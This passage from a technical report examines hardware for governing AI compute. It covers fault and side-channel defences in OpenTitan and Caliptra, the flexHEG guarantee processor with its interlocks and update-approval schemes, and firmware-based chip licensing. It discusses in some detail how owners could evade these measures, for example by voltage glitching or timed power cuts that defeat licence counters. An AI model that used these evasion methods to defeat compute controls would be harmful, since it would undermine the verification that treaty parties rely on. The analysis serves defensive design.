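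Lockstep does not detect a wrong value that both copies read from the same memory. To catch such errors, the second-generation Earl Grey, which is still in development, stores seven check bits with every 32 bits of data in its main memory. It also scrambles the data and their addresses, according to OpenTitan's datasheet. Someone who reads the memory cells with a probe therefore does not learn the keys or find an obvious place to aim a laser.

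Duplicating the core also doesn't protect against software bugs, because both copies run the same code. The new Earl Grey supports CHERIoT, an extension of the processor's instruction set that gives every pointer hardware-enforced limits on the memory it can reach. This should stop buffer overflows like those that Positive Technologies found in Intel's Management Engine in 2017.

Masking protects keys from an attacker who measures power use. A circuit uses slightly different amounts of power when it handles a 0 or a 1, and over thousands of measurements these differences can reveal a key. A masked circuit splits each secret bit into two parts, one of them random:

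secret bit = part 1 XOR part 2

Masking splits each secret bit into two parts whose XOR equals the bit. XOR gives 1 when the parts differ and 0 when they match, so a secret 1 is stored as 0 and 1 half the time and as 1 and 0 the other half. Measuring either part alone therefore reveals nothing about the secret. The second-generation Earl Grey uses this two-part masking for AES encryption and for KMAC, a function that authenticates data with a key. An attacker can still combine measurements of both parts, but this usually takes many more measurements, which is a serious obstacle for a thief but less of one for an owner who has the chip for years.

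CHIPS Alliance expects electrical noise to give Caliptra some natural protection, because Caliptra occupies less than 1 mm² of a large chip whose other circuits create noise. Chip makers would be unwise to rely on this, because Caliptra is among the first parts to start and derives important keys at that stage, when many of the other circuits may still be idle.

Life-cycle states address the kind of debug-function misuse that weakened several Nvidia and AMD products. A Caliptra chip moves from an unprovisioned state to manufacturing and then to production, where its debug port is locked. If someone unlocks the port, the hardware first erases the secrets and replaces the device's secret with a well-known debug value. An attacker could then inspect the processor but could not use it to sign reports with the chip's real identity. Caliptra's certificates also record whether debugging was locked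 and whether the chip maker has disabled rollback protection, so a verifier can reject chips with unsafe settings.

Post-quantum signatures guard against a future attacker who uses a quantum computer to calculate the manufacturer's private key from its public key. Such an attacker could sign any firmware, and the manufacturer could not change the verification code in a chip's boot ROM. Earl Grey can verify firmware with SLH-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme. Caliptra can require both a conventional signature and one made with ML-DSA, another post-quantum scheme, so an attacker would have to break both schemes. ML-DSA signatures are much larger, at 4,627 bytes compared with 96 for the conventional signature.

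### A corrupted signature check

Suppose that start-up code stores the result of a signature check as one bit, with 0 for failure and 1 for success. An attacker loads unsigned firmware and disturbs the voltage during the check. The firmware will run if the disturbance flips the bit or makes the processor skip the instruction that stops start-up after a failure. Assume that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing each error and that the attacker can try every three seconds. These figures are close to those for the Berlin attack.

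Encoded control values remove the first route. The code could represent failure as 01011010 and success as 10100101, which differ in all eight bits. If a fault flips one bit of the failure value, the result matches neither value, and the chip stops.

The attacker can still skip an instruction, so the code should also repeat the decision, which forces the attacker to cause two successful faults during the same start-up. CHIPS Alliance lists redundant decisions in critical code among its measures against glitching. Two successes are extremely unlikely if the faults are independent, but an attacker who has found the right timing for one may be able to repeat it. The third row of the table assumes that defeating the first check raises the chance of defeating the second to 1 in 10.

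| Design | Chance per attempt | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One bit, checked once | About 1 in 500 | 25 minutes |
| Encoded value, checked once | 1 in 1,000 | 50 minutes |
| Encoded value, checked twice, related faults | 1 in 10,000 | 8 hours |
| Encoded value, checked twice, independent faults | 1 in 1,000,000 | 35 days |

An owner could easily wait 35 days, so the chip also needs to respond to failed attacks. If firmware passes the first check and fails the second, something has almost certainly gone wrong. OpenTitan's alert handler collects warnings from across the chip and can escalate its response, from interrupting the software to wiping secrets and resetting the chip.

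If the chip permanently erased its keys after ten such warnings, an attacker would defeat about one chip in a hundred if the faults were independent, but about two in three if they were related. Designers can make the faults more independent by adding a random delay between the two checks, which makes the second fault harder to time. The chip would also have to keep its count of warnings through power cuts, and a faulty power supply could occasionally make it erase an honest owner's keys.

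### Outside tests and formal proofs

Fraunhofer IIS's *Transparent, customizable, post-quantum secure, and CRA-compliant* states that only laboratory testing can show whether open-source hardware withstands physical attacks. Reading a design does not show, for example, how the finished chip behaves when attacked with a laser.

*OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, from the German laboratory Fraunhofer AISEC, describes security tests on both engineering samples and production chips of OpenTitan. The laboratory's staff opened the packages with chemicals and high-precision milling, located important circuits by the faint light they emitted, and attacked them with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. They also tried to extract keys through side channels. They tested the processor core, the memory and the cryptographic circuits, assuming a very capable attacker with physical access.

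The laboratory concludes that OpenTitan's security model is robust, and says the work identified vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip. But its public account does not list individual flaws, fixes or the effort each attack took. Fraunhofer AISEC also worked with Google and lowRISC, and its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* announces that Fraunhofer has joined the project as a testing partner. A rival government would probably want to repeat the tests in its own laboratory. It could start from the project's open-source test tools, which is an advantage over a closed chip.

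NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, reviewed Caliptra in October 2023. The review's goals included checking that attackers could not bypass the firmware checks or silently drop a measurement, and assessing the defences against fault injection. The review predates version 2.0, so it did not cover the MCU, where a governance program would run.

Caliptra's own specification describes a weakness in version 1.0. During manufacture, each chip sends its public key to the manufacturer's certificate system. An attacker on the production line could substitute a different key, obtain a genuine certificate for it, and then sign reports without a real chip. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of these certificate requests. Caliptra also lets a buyer add random data to the chip's fuses after delivery, which produces a new device key that someone who stole the chip's secrets before then cannot calculate.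 If Caliptra were used for governance, an inspector would have to supervise this step and register the new key, because the owner might otherwise register a key from another device.

The formal proofs cover the narrower question of whether Ibex, the processor core in OpenTitan, follows the RISC-V specification. lowRISC's *Open source correctness proof for Ibex* reports a proof that, given equivalent inputs, the core's circuit design and a mathematical version of the specification always produce the same memory operations in the same order. This rules out a large class of design mistakes, including a hidden instruction that changes what the core writes to memory. Anyone can repeat the proof with free software in under 45 minutes on a good machine.

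lowRISC notes exceptions for how the core fetches instructions, for behaviour that the specification leaves undefined and for the exact configuration tested. The proof also covers only the core. It does not show that the cryptographic circuits hide their keys or that the start-up code checks the right signature. Nvidia's proofs concern firmware instead, so a thorough verifier would want both kinds.

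A separate formal analysis of faults shows that the countermeasures in OpenTitan's CPU withstand any single flipped bit, but real attacks can disturb several bits at once. Assurance for the rest of Earl Grey comes mainly from testing. Google reports that more than 40,000 tests run every night and exercise over 90% of the design.

### Checking the manufactured chip

Open design files could settle many of the doubts a treaty partner would have about Nvidia's firmware. Chinese engineers could read every line of Caliptra's start-up code and look for a hidden exemption for American companies. They would have less say over later versions, because the four American founding companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote.

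The published files are also incomplete. lowRISC explains that an OpenTitan chip needs proprietary parts from chip makers and factories, including memories, sensors and the source of random numbers. Without changing the public design, a manufacturer could secretly make the random numbers predictable and then guess the keys the chip generates from them. Even publishing a complete design would not prove that a factory had followed it.

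Inspectors could take chips at random, strip them layer by layer and compare electron-microscope images with the approved layout. At 5 nanometres per pixel, each layer would require about 40 billion pixels for a 1 mm² block such as Caliptra, and 32 trillion for an 800 mm² accelerator die. Inspecting only the small block would require much less imaging, but a malicious circuit elsewhere on the die could still interfere with the block's inputs. Inspectors would also need the factory's layout, which usually contains confidential data.

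Imaging destroys the sampled chips and can't establish with certainty whether the chips left in service have been altered. It works well if a factory has altered a large share of the chips. If only 10 chips in 100,000 were altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including one. Those odds might be acceptable for metering but not for cluster limits.

Inspectors could also reduce the risk of a hardware backdoor by running the open design on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose basic circuits the user connects after manufacture. They could compile the design themselves and load it onto FPGAs bought from an ordinary supplier. The FPGA's manufacturer would find it harder to prepare a useful backdoor because it would not know in advance which circuits would hold the key or check the signature. lowRISC already recommends FPGA boards as an easy way to start working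 with OpenTitan.

An FPGA is slower and larger than a dedicated chip of the same design, but it would be adequate for a simple meter. The harder problem is that the owner might load a different design. To prevent this, the FPGA needs its own secure start-up circuit, which is fixed in silicon and usually proprietary. Inspectors would therefore still have to trust some hardware, though less of it.

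The remaining option is to install processors from several makers and compare their outputs. An American, a Chinese and a European processor could each receive the same counter reading, calculate the total and sign it with its own key. If one factory had added a backdoor that lowered the total, its processor's result would differ from the others. Requiring all three to agree prevents any single maker from hiding computation, although it also lets any one of them stop the reports by sabotage.

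Comparing the processors' answers cannot reveal one that answers correctly while leaking the owner's data, so each processor should receive only the data it needs. The comparison also fails if the shared counter is wrong. Using OpenTitan in all three chips would give them the same design flaws, just as reference code caused related flaws in Intel and AMD products. Separately written designs would be safer but would triple the auditors' work.

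Comparing several processors looks like the strongest of these methods for a meter, because it checks every report instead of a sample and doesn't require trusting any one factory. Imaging would be a useful addition. FPGAs are more attractive for an early system, while governments are still negotiating who will manufacture the permanent chips.

### Whether openness helps attackers

An attacker can read OpenTitan's start-up code to find the best instruction to disturb, rehearse the attack in simulation and use the project's tools to refine it on a real chip. A closed design makes each step slower.

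The usual reply is that secrecy is a poor long-term defence. The Berlin researchers decrypted AMD's secret firmware after breaking into one processor, and a leak exposed AMI's source code for server management controllers. Flaws in Intel's closed engine remained in eight generations of Core processors before outsiders reported them. Publishing a design gives honest researchers a chance to find such flaws earlier, and well-funded attackers can often reconstruct a closed design anyway.

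This reply is convincing for flaws that an update can fix. It is weaker for boot ROMs and physical defences, because publishing a flaw after a million chips are in service helps attackers immediately, and the manufacturer cannot repair those chips. It therefore makes sense to invite attacks on a governance processor before mass production, by giving outside laboratories test chips and leaving enough time to change the silicon.

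## The flexHEG guarantee processor

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposal for a processor designed for governance from the start, unlike OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are building blocks that somebody would have to adapt. David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research agency, came up with the concept and developed it with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann in a series of reports in 2024 and 2025.

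In the flexHEG design, an accelerator shares a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, the design's term for a governance processor. The guarantee processor monitors the accelerator, checks whether its work complies with a rule and signs a certificate with the result. A certificate might state that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without giving the exact number or any details of the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* makes enforcement optional. With some firmware, the processor would only produce certificates, which the owner could send to a regulator or keep. With other firmware, it would also block work that broke a rule.

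Dalrymple's original, more ambitious idea was for chips to enforce an internationally agreed set of rules entirely on their own, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. By April 2025 the group had concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot distinguish between someone searching a computer system for flaws to repair and someone searching for flaws to exploit. Many safety properties of AI models are also too vague for a chip to check.

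### What the processor needs

Petrie and Aarne set out 25 design goals for the whole system and a separate list of properties for the processor. The table draws on both:

| Requirement | Purpose | What an owner could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose logic | New rules without new hardware | Switch to a kind of training that the old rules do not cover |
| Access to workload data | Checking the work itself | Describe a training run as something harmless |
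| Trusted clock | Making licences and updates expire on time | Slow the clock and keep using old rules |
| Secure random numbers | Unpredictable keys and spot checks | Guess which results the processor will check and falsify the others |
| Control over the accelerator | Blocking forbidden work, if the rules require it | Ignore a failed check |
| Updates approved by agreed parties | Preventing anyone from changing the rules alone | Install firmware that approves everything |

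The workload data could come from the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters or power use. Petrie and Aarne prefer to combine several sources, because an owner who falsified one would have to make the others match.

The processor could time a licence by counting the accelerator's clock cycles instead of using a real clock. But an owner could then leave the chip idle and use the remaining cycles after the licence should have expired. Petrie and Aarne suggest limiting this by requiring usage reports, which would bring back some of the reporting that on-chip rules were meant to avoid.

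### An interlock on the data path

A processor that monitors the accelerator from outside its data path depends on readings that someone may be able to change. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator.

An interlock collects its own evidence, which reduces the need to trust the accelerator. If an owner altered an accelerator so that its logs left out half the data it exchanged with other chips, a processor that relied on those logs would miss that data. An interlock would still record every message, because all of them pass through it. The verifier can therefore treat the accelerator as a black box, which would help if the maker refused to reveal its design.

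The interlock cannot observe how much arithmetic the accelerator does between receiving data and sending out a result. It still needs the counters, the program code or the power readings to work that out. It could also calculate an upper limit by assuming the accelerator ran at full speed whenever it was on. That would be hard to cheat, but it would give a chip working at half its maximum speed a count twice the true one.

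The design is most useful for work spread across many accelerators. Each one, seen alone, is just multiplying matrices, and only the movement of data between them shows that they are training a single model. Petrie and Aarne describe how interlocks could control that movement with encryption:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor works out its own list of recipients.
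3. It asks an outside governance service to approve the list and supply the recipients' public keys. In a decentralised version, it looks up the keys in a local table instead.
4. It generates a random session key for the data it will send.
5. It encrypts the session key separately for each recipient and sends it.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the data.

A chip without the session key can't read the data, so the interlocks can restrict a training run to approved chips. If the governance service has to approve every list of chips, regulators also learn the cluster's layout before the run begins.

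To keep encrypted communication fast, each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. An attacker who broke into one recipient could therefore read everything the sender transmitted with that key and forge messages in the sender's name. The sender could occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with its private key, but this would expose forgeries only after the fact. Some network switches do arithmetic on the data passing through them, so they would need their own guarantee processors to decrypt it first.

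### Following computation from chip to chip

In the earlier example of a metered training run, the owner got below the reporting threshold by leaving 2,000 of the 20,000 chips out of the report. Petrie and Aarne propose a counting method that makes this harder, because the count travels with the data.

Before a run, the operator switches each accelerator off long enough to clear its memory. Its interlock then takes a new identity and sets its count to zero. From then on, it keeps a log with an entry for each chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. Whenever it sends data, it sends this log first. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log and keeps the higher count for chips already listed.

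The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, chip A would add the 3,000 that chip B reports to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so the total is correctly 3,000.

Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would be 28 MB. That adds little to a transfer of several gigabytes, but it would double a 28 MB transfer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some chips could summarise the counts for whole groups.

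An owner could still use the 2,000 missing chips if they had no interlocks, but the results from those chips would reach the other chips as outside data with no valid log. The interlocks can't reject all outside data, because ordinary training data also comes from outside. Petrie and Aarne would either have an auditor inspect samples of the data and sign its fingerprint, or have the interlocks accept only data whose fingerprint somebody had recorded some time earlier, for instance on a public blockchain.

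The right delay depends on the kind of cheating it is meant to prevent. Chips working on the same run exchange updates constantly, so even a delay of a few seconds could slow them badly. Preventing an owner from continuing an old run under a new name would require a delay of months. If chips halted at 10²⁶ operations and outside data was delayed by three months, an owner who wanted 10²⁷ operations would need ten runs and well over two years.

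This method could also close the loophole that Ansari describes, in which an unreleased "teacher" model trains a smaller one. If both models ran on chips with interlocks, the teacher's output would carry the record of the teacher's training, and the smaller model's count would include that training.

### Five places for the processor

Petrie and Aarne consider several locations for the guarantee processor, which differ mainly in how much it could observe and how soon it could be ready.

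| Placement | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's die | Direct access to the chip's state through signals that are hard to alter | Needs the chip maker's help and a new design |
| On a separate chiplet in the package | A small, dedicated design that auditors can examine separately | Space near the die is scarce, because distance slows access to memory |
| In the high-bandwidth memory | Direct access to model weights and intermediate results | Today's memory stacks have little or no programmable logic |
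| On the network card | Direct view of traffic between servers, on a part that operators can replace | Much of the traffic between GPUs never reaches the card |
| In a spare PCIe slot | Easy to add to existing servers | Off the main data path, so easier to remove or deceive |

The memory stack is the least obvious place for the guarantee processor. Memory makers are trying to add small processors to their stacks to do some calculations without moving the data. A guarantee processor there could take snapshots of a model during training and recheck some of the accelerator's results. All leading accelerators need this kind of memory, and it is hard to manufacture, so one design could cover products from several chip makers. But this option depends on a product that memory makers are still developing.

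An interlock closer to the compute die misses less of the data traffic but has to process data faster. An H100 can exchange about 3 TB a second with its memory, 900 GB with other GPUs over NVLink and 128 GB over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne would ideally give the guarantee processor access to a simple buffer on the data path and control over separate encryption hardware, so that auditors would not have to examine all the circuits that move data at full speed.

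A PCIe device is the easiest to install, but, as with a server's management card, the important data does not have to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card for a first system that an outside group could build.

### Network cards and Amazon's Nitro

Amazon's Nitro system shows that a network card can serve as a security boundary in a large commercial cloud. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nitro moves security-sensitive work from the server's main processor to a card, which helps keep customers' virtual machines apart. Amazon planned to fit its own network cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, so a company other than Nvidia can supply this part. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the new cards would let Amazon encrypt all traffic between servers.

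Modern network cards already have much of what an interlock needs. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 has programmable processors and encryption hardware, and it carries up to 800 gigabits (100 GB) a second. A card can also read an accelerator's memory directly when Nvidia's confidential-computing mode is off.

Nitro is a weaker precedent for resisting a server's owner. Amazon designs and installs the cards and controls the building, and the customers it wants to keep apart cannot touch the hardware. Under a governance rule, Amazon itself would have a reason to cheat. It could open the server, connect a second card or route traffic around the first one. Unlike Nitro, a network-card interlock would therefore need an enclosure around all the other routes into the accelerator.

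The layout of an NVL72 also limits what a network card can observe. The rack's 72 GPUs exchange data through nine NVLink switches, while the network cards connect the rack to the rest of the cluster. A job that fits in one rack can run for weeks without sending any GPU-to-GPU traffic through a network card. Nvidia's standard Hopper servers had eight GPUs each, so the number of GPUs that can exchange data without using a network card has grown ninefold.

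How much this matters depends on the rule. At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU, the speed in the earlier example, one rack would take almost nine years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. Faster GPUs would shorten the time, but a developer who wanted to finish quickly would still need many racks. A run on 20,000 GPUs would fill about 278 racks, which would have to exchange updates through their network cards. A card could therefore detect a frontier training run or enforce a limit on cluster size, even if it missed most of the traffic.

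Fine-tuning is much easier to hide. A run using 1% of the threshold, or 10²³ operations, would take the same rack about 32 days. A network card might record a model arriving and a changed model leaving a month later, but nothing about what the owner did to it in between. An interlock on only the cards that connect racks for training would miss both transfers, because the NVL72 uses a separate network for internet traffic and saved copies of models.

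Three approaches could plausibly close this gap. Nvidia could add guarantee processors to the NVLink switches, but it would have to agree to do so, and encryption would have to be much faster. The network card could regularly read the GPUs' memory, but an owner might falsify those readings. Or a regulator could seal the whole rack and treat it as one very large accelerator, with interlocks on every cable that leaves it. Sealing the rack looks like the most practical way to enforce a cap on total training, but it would not help enforce a rule about what happens inside the rack.

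### How much computing power it needs

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to recalculate some of the accelerator's results and compare the answers. They count 192 compute units on a Blackwell GPU and propose a processor fast enough to check the work of one, which requires about 0.52% as much computing power as the whole GPU.

If the processor rechecks one block of results in every 192, chosen at random, a single false block has a 99.5% chance of escaping detection. An owner who falsified 133 blocks would have about a 50% chance of avoiding detection, and one who falsified 882 would have about a 1% chance. The check is therefore likely to catch large-scale cheating but miss a few false results. It would also have to tolerate small rounding differences, because two chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers.

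Even 1/192 of a GPU's computing power is a lot for a security processor. On a chip with the H100's peak speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations a second, that share is about 10¹³ operations a second. An ordinary core doing one operation per cycle at 1 GHz would be roughly 10,000 times too slow. The guarantee processor would need its own matrix-arithmetic hardware, which auditors would also have to examine, or it would have to check far fewer results. Petrie and Aarne accept that less computing power could be workable.

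Encryption is the other large job. Petrie and Aarne assume AES-GCM, a standard method that both hides data and reveals changes to it. They estimate about 50 operations per byte for the encryption and another 25 for the check that nobody has altered the data, or 75 in total:

share of the GPU's computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Data to encrypt | Bytes per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
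|---|---|---|---|
| All memory traffic | 3 TB | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11.4% |
| All NVLink traffic | 900 GB | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3.4% |
| All PCIe traffic | 128 GB | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne's formula for PCIe repeats the 3 TB figure by mistake, but their answer of 0.5% is right for 128 GB. The estimates are rough, and dedicated encryption circuits could do better. Even so, they help explain why a network card is appealing, since it has the least data to encrypt and often already has the circuits. Encryption can also add very little delay, because AES-GCM lets the hardware prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives.

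AES-GCM requires the sender to give each message a number that it never reuses with the same key, because even one repetition could help an attacker work out the key. If an owner could reset the interlock's counter without forcing the interlock to choose a new key, the encryption might fail even on genuine hardware with correct firmware.

An interlock too slow to protect all the data could authenticate a secret, random selection of blocks. If it authenticated one block in 100 and the recipient checked all of the authenticated blocks, an attacker who changed 300 blocks would have about a 5% chance of avoiding detection. But the data would no longer be confidential, and Petrie and Aarne concede that it would be much harder to prove that a rule had been followed.

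Storage becomes a problem in the most detailed version of the design, in which developers declare every operation and the processors check the declarations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would produce about 10 KB of records a second, which would fill the 1 MB of program storage on the first OpenTitan Earl Grey chip in under two minutes. Three months of records from one accelerator, about 78 GB, would fit on an ordinary drive. But a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 GB a second, so no single processor could keep the full record, and the processors would have to divide the analysis.

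### Who approves an update

Only Nvidia can sign the firmware for its GPUs. A guarantee processor would instead hold the public keys of n parties and install an update only if at least k of them had validly signed it (a "k of n" rule). Petrie and Aarne suggest that making a small change to a threshold could require fewer signatures than replacing the firmware completely. An update could also change whose signatures count.

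Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that powerful states would accept a majority vote on updates. If an update needed five votes out of seven, a country with fewer than three votes could not block it alone, and the others could agree on a rule that slowed down only the chips that country used. They therefore start from a simpler arrangement, in which a small group of major states or blocs must all sign every change.

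A unanimous rule protects against abuse, but it lets the most risk-tolerant member decide how strict the rules can be. Also, if one member permanently lost its signing key, the group could not approve any more updates, including one to replace that key. A "k of n" rule would still work after the loss of a few keys.

The owner also has to install the update. For certificates alone, voluntary updates may be enough, because each certificate can identify the rules it refers to and a verifier can reject old ones. Enforcement requires more than voluntary updates, so Aarne and Petrie would make each version expire after, for example, three months. A chip not updated by then would lock itself or allow only a limited set of basic uses.

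Expiry lets any approver threaten to stop all the chips by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the current version. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones in its own data centres. If an extension needed two signatures out of three, two approvers could refuse to sign until the third gave in to their demands.

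Attestation and rollback protection would help, because chips could prove which version they were running and could not return to an older one. A state could still run the old version on chips it claimed had gone missing. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so an approver could not secretly sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

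A permanent set of basic rights would limit the approvers' power. Small clusters, for example, could always run without a current licence. But if someone found a flaw in the firmware that guaranteed those rights, owners could refuse the repair.

### Deployment time and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to reach most frontier computing. They assume that the stock of computing power keeps growing quickly. If growth slowed, older chips would remain important for longer.

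The report also set a target of large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might use them for many years afterwards. Integrated hardware would miss that target. Even on the shortest estimate, chip makers who started when the report appeared in April 2025 would not have finished until late 2028. The target was realistic only for firmware updates and parts that operators could add to existing servers.

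For those parts, Petrie and Aarne expected deployment in two to four years if integration was easy, or between 2027 and 2029 if work started immediately. They proposed spending $10 million to $100 million on four projects: a tamper-evident enclosure, an open-source guarantee processor, a reliable record of computation, and software to check that record against rules. Their estimates for the four add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the results. That is modest for a large chip company, but money would not solve the access problem, because chip designers or data-centre operators would have to help install the parts.

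The prototypes described in the group's reports are much simpler than the full design. In August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* expressed hope that convincing prototypes could be demonstrated by the end of 2025. It rated the components between 2 and 6 on a standard nine-point scale of technological readiness and set a target of at least 7, which means a prototype working in realistic conditions.

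The same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described a proof of concept that engineers were building from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. The power-measuring prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025 is a useful test of one kind of measurement, but a power monitor is not an interlock, because the accelerator can work without it.

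None of these reports documents a complete system with an interlock, an enclosure and updates that several parties must approve. They do not establish whether anyone met the 2025 goal or had built such a system by late 2026. The published design still needs so much engineering that mass deployment in 2027 looks unrealistic for anything beyond firmware changes, simple monitors and physical seals.

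### Cost, central control and state attackers

The guarantee processor may be cheap compared with the accelerator, but rival governments might each insist on supplying one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that fitting a chip with processors from two blocs and comparing their outputs might raise the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, an increase they do not consider prohibitive. For 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, the difference would be $200 million. A government worried about a dangerous arms race might pay that, but a company would probably pay it only if its competitors had to.

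Cloud companies would also have to change how they work. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the largest ones already have their own network hardware and ways of setting up clusters, and that replacing these would be possible but costly. Amazon's experience with Nitro shows that a cloud company can build such a card for itself, but a flexHEG card would have to satisfy outsiders who did not trust Amazon.

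Central control is a more serious objection, because a processor that can block dangerous training can also block a political opponent's work or a foreign competitor's chips. Petrie and colleagues reply that the design would be open source and would never send information without the owner's permission. Owners could also compile the updates themselves and run their chips offline. Aarne and Petrie add that several states would have to approve each rule, and that only specialised AI chips, not personal devices, should have enforcement features.

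These safeguards became weaker as the proposal developed. In its 2024 memo, the group argued that local checks would remove the need for chip registers, location tracking and even human inspections. By April 2025, it thought early versions would in practice need occasional inspections, which would require a register of owners and locations. Even if a chip sends nothing in secret, its owner has limited privacy if a government can demand a certificate and punish anyone who refuses.

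*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that a processor used only for verification, with no enforcement, would give governments no coercive power they did not already have. This is the flexHEG group's best reply to concerns about coercion. It is mostly right about direct control, since the processor could not switch anything off. It is less convincing about surveillance, because a government that can easily demand reliable reports from every data centre is likely to demand more of them.

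State attackers may break into finished devices, and they may also take part in designing them. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could propose an enclosure with a hidden weakness to a particular kind of laser, or an interlock whose electrical signals interfere with each other under rare conditions. Such flaws would be very difficult to rule out. Aarne and Petrie recommend that rivals design the enclosure together and justify every choice to each other, so that a strange decision would attract attention.

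Petrie and Aarne think the system is secure enough if cheating is not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, with inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies providing further protection. They do not claim that it would be unbreakable. Their standard is reasonable for a treaty that relies on verification, because a state would have to deceive inspectors about thousands of devices for years.

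A secret bypass is harder to accept in chips that enforce rules than in chips that only verify compliance. If one state secretly found a way to disable the interlocks on its own accelerators, it could refuse to sign any change to the rules while its rivals remained bound by restrictions it could ignore. Aarne and Petrie concede that even the possibility of this might make an agreement based on enforcement unacceptable to major states. They think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, because a state that caught another cheating could respond immediately, without first having to disable the interlocks on its own chips.

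## Chip licensing in firmware and in off-switches spread across the chip

Licensing requires much less judgement than blocking forbidden work, because a guarantee processor must first identify what the accelerator is doing. A licensed chip works until it has used up an allowance, then stops unless its owner has obtained another licence from a regulator. This is usually called offline licensing because the chip checks a signed file itself and doesn't need a live connection to the regulator.

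O'Gara and colleagues point to a similar product that Intel already sells, Intel On Demand, which keeps some functions of a processor locked until the customer buys a licence. A governance licence has to withstand more determined attacks, because an owner who defeats it gains the use of a whole accelerator rather than an extra feature.

James Petrie, one of the flexHEG designers, has proposed two versions of chip licensing. One adds a licence check to the firmware of a processor already on the chip. The other builds thousands of small checking circuits into the chip.

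### A licence check in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a licence as a small signed file containing the chip's device ID, a licence ID and a number of clock cycles. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at 2 billion cycles a second. He counts cycles because every AI chip can track them and because the aim is only to switch the chip on or off. The process has five steps:

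1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's device ID. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence and sends it back, perhaps through the manufacturer's servers. An owner whose data centre is offline could do this by email.
2. After secure boot, the firmware looks for a stored licence and checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the device ID matches, that the licence ID is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible number.
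3. The chip records the licence ID as used and then adds the allowance to its meter. The order matters, because an owner could otherwise cut the power between the two actions and use the licence again.
4. The meter goes down as the chip runs.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another stored licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute until the owner supplies one.

An owner can get around this unless four things hold:

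- Secure boot has to work, or the owner could install firmware without the licence check.
- Rollback protection has to reject releases from before licensing began. On a chip already in use, the owner has to raise the minimum version when installing the new firmware, and the regulator should ask for an attestation that this has happened.
- Protected storage has to keep the device ID and the record of used licences where the owner cannot change them. Signing the record isn't enough, because an owner could copy the memory before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards.
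- The number in that record must never go down. A counter with this property is called a monotonic counter.

Petrie suggests building the counter from spare eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore. A chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one, monthly licences would need 60 over five years and weekly licences about 260. A chip with few spare fuses would therefore need longer licences, so it would keep working for longer if stolen.

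Petrie infers from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 has the necessary security features, though he could not tell how much protected memory is free. According to the brief, secure boot and rollback protection are features of a separate controller on the GPU's board. If the licence record also had to be stored on that controller, an owner could try to replace the controller or interfere with its connection to the GPU.

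### Keeping the count through a power cut

In Petrie's basic design, the chip loses the rest of its licence when the power goes off. This is safe but wasteful, because an honest owner whose power failed on the second day of a 30-day licence would lose about four weeks of computing.

The alternative is to save the count regularly. Suppose a licence allows as many operations as the chip can do in thirty days. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. If the firmware saves the count every hour, a power cut just before a save leaves up to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations uncounted.

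That is only 0.14% of the licence, but the owner can do it again. An owner who cut the power at the 59th minute every time would stop the saved count from changing and never use up the licence. If restarting took five minutes, the chip would still run 92% of the time. Developers already save copies of a model during training, so they could resume from the last copy.

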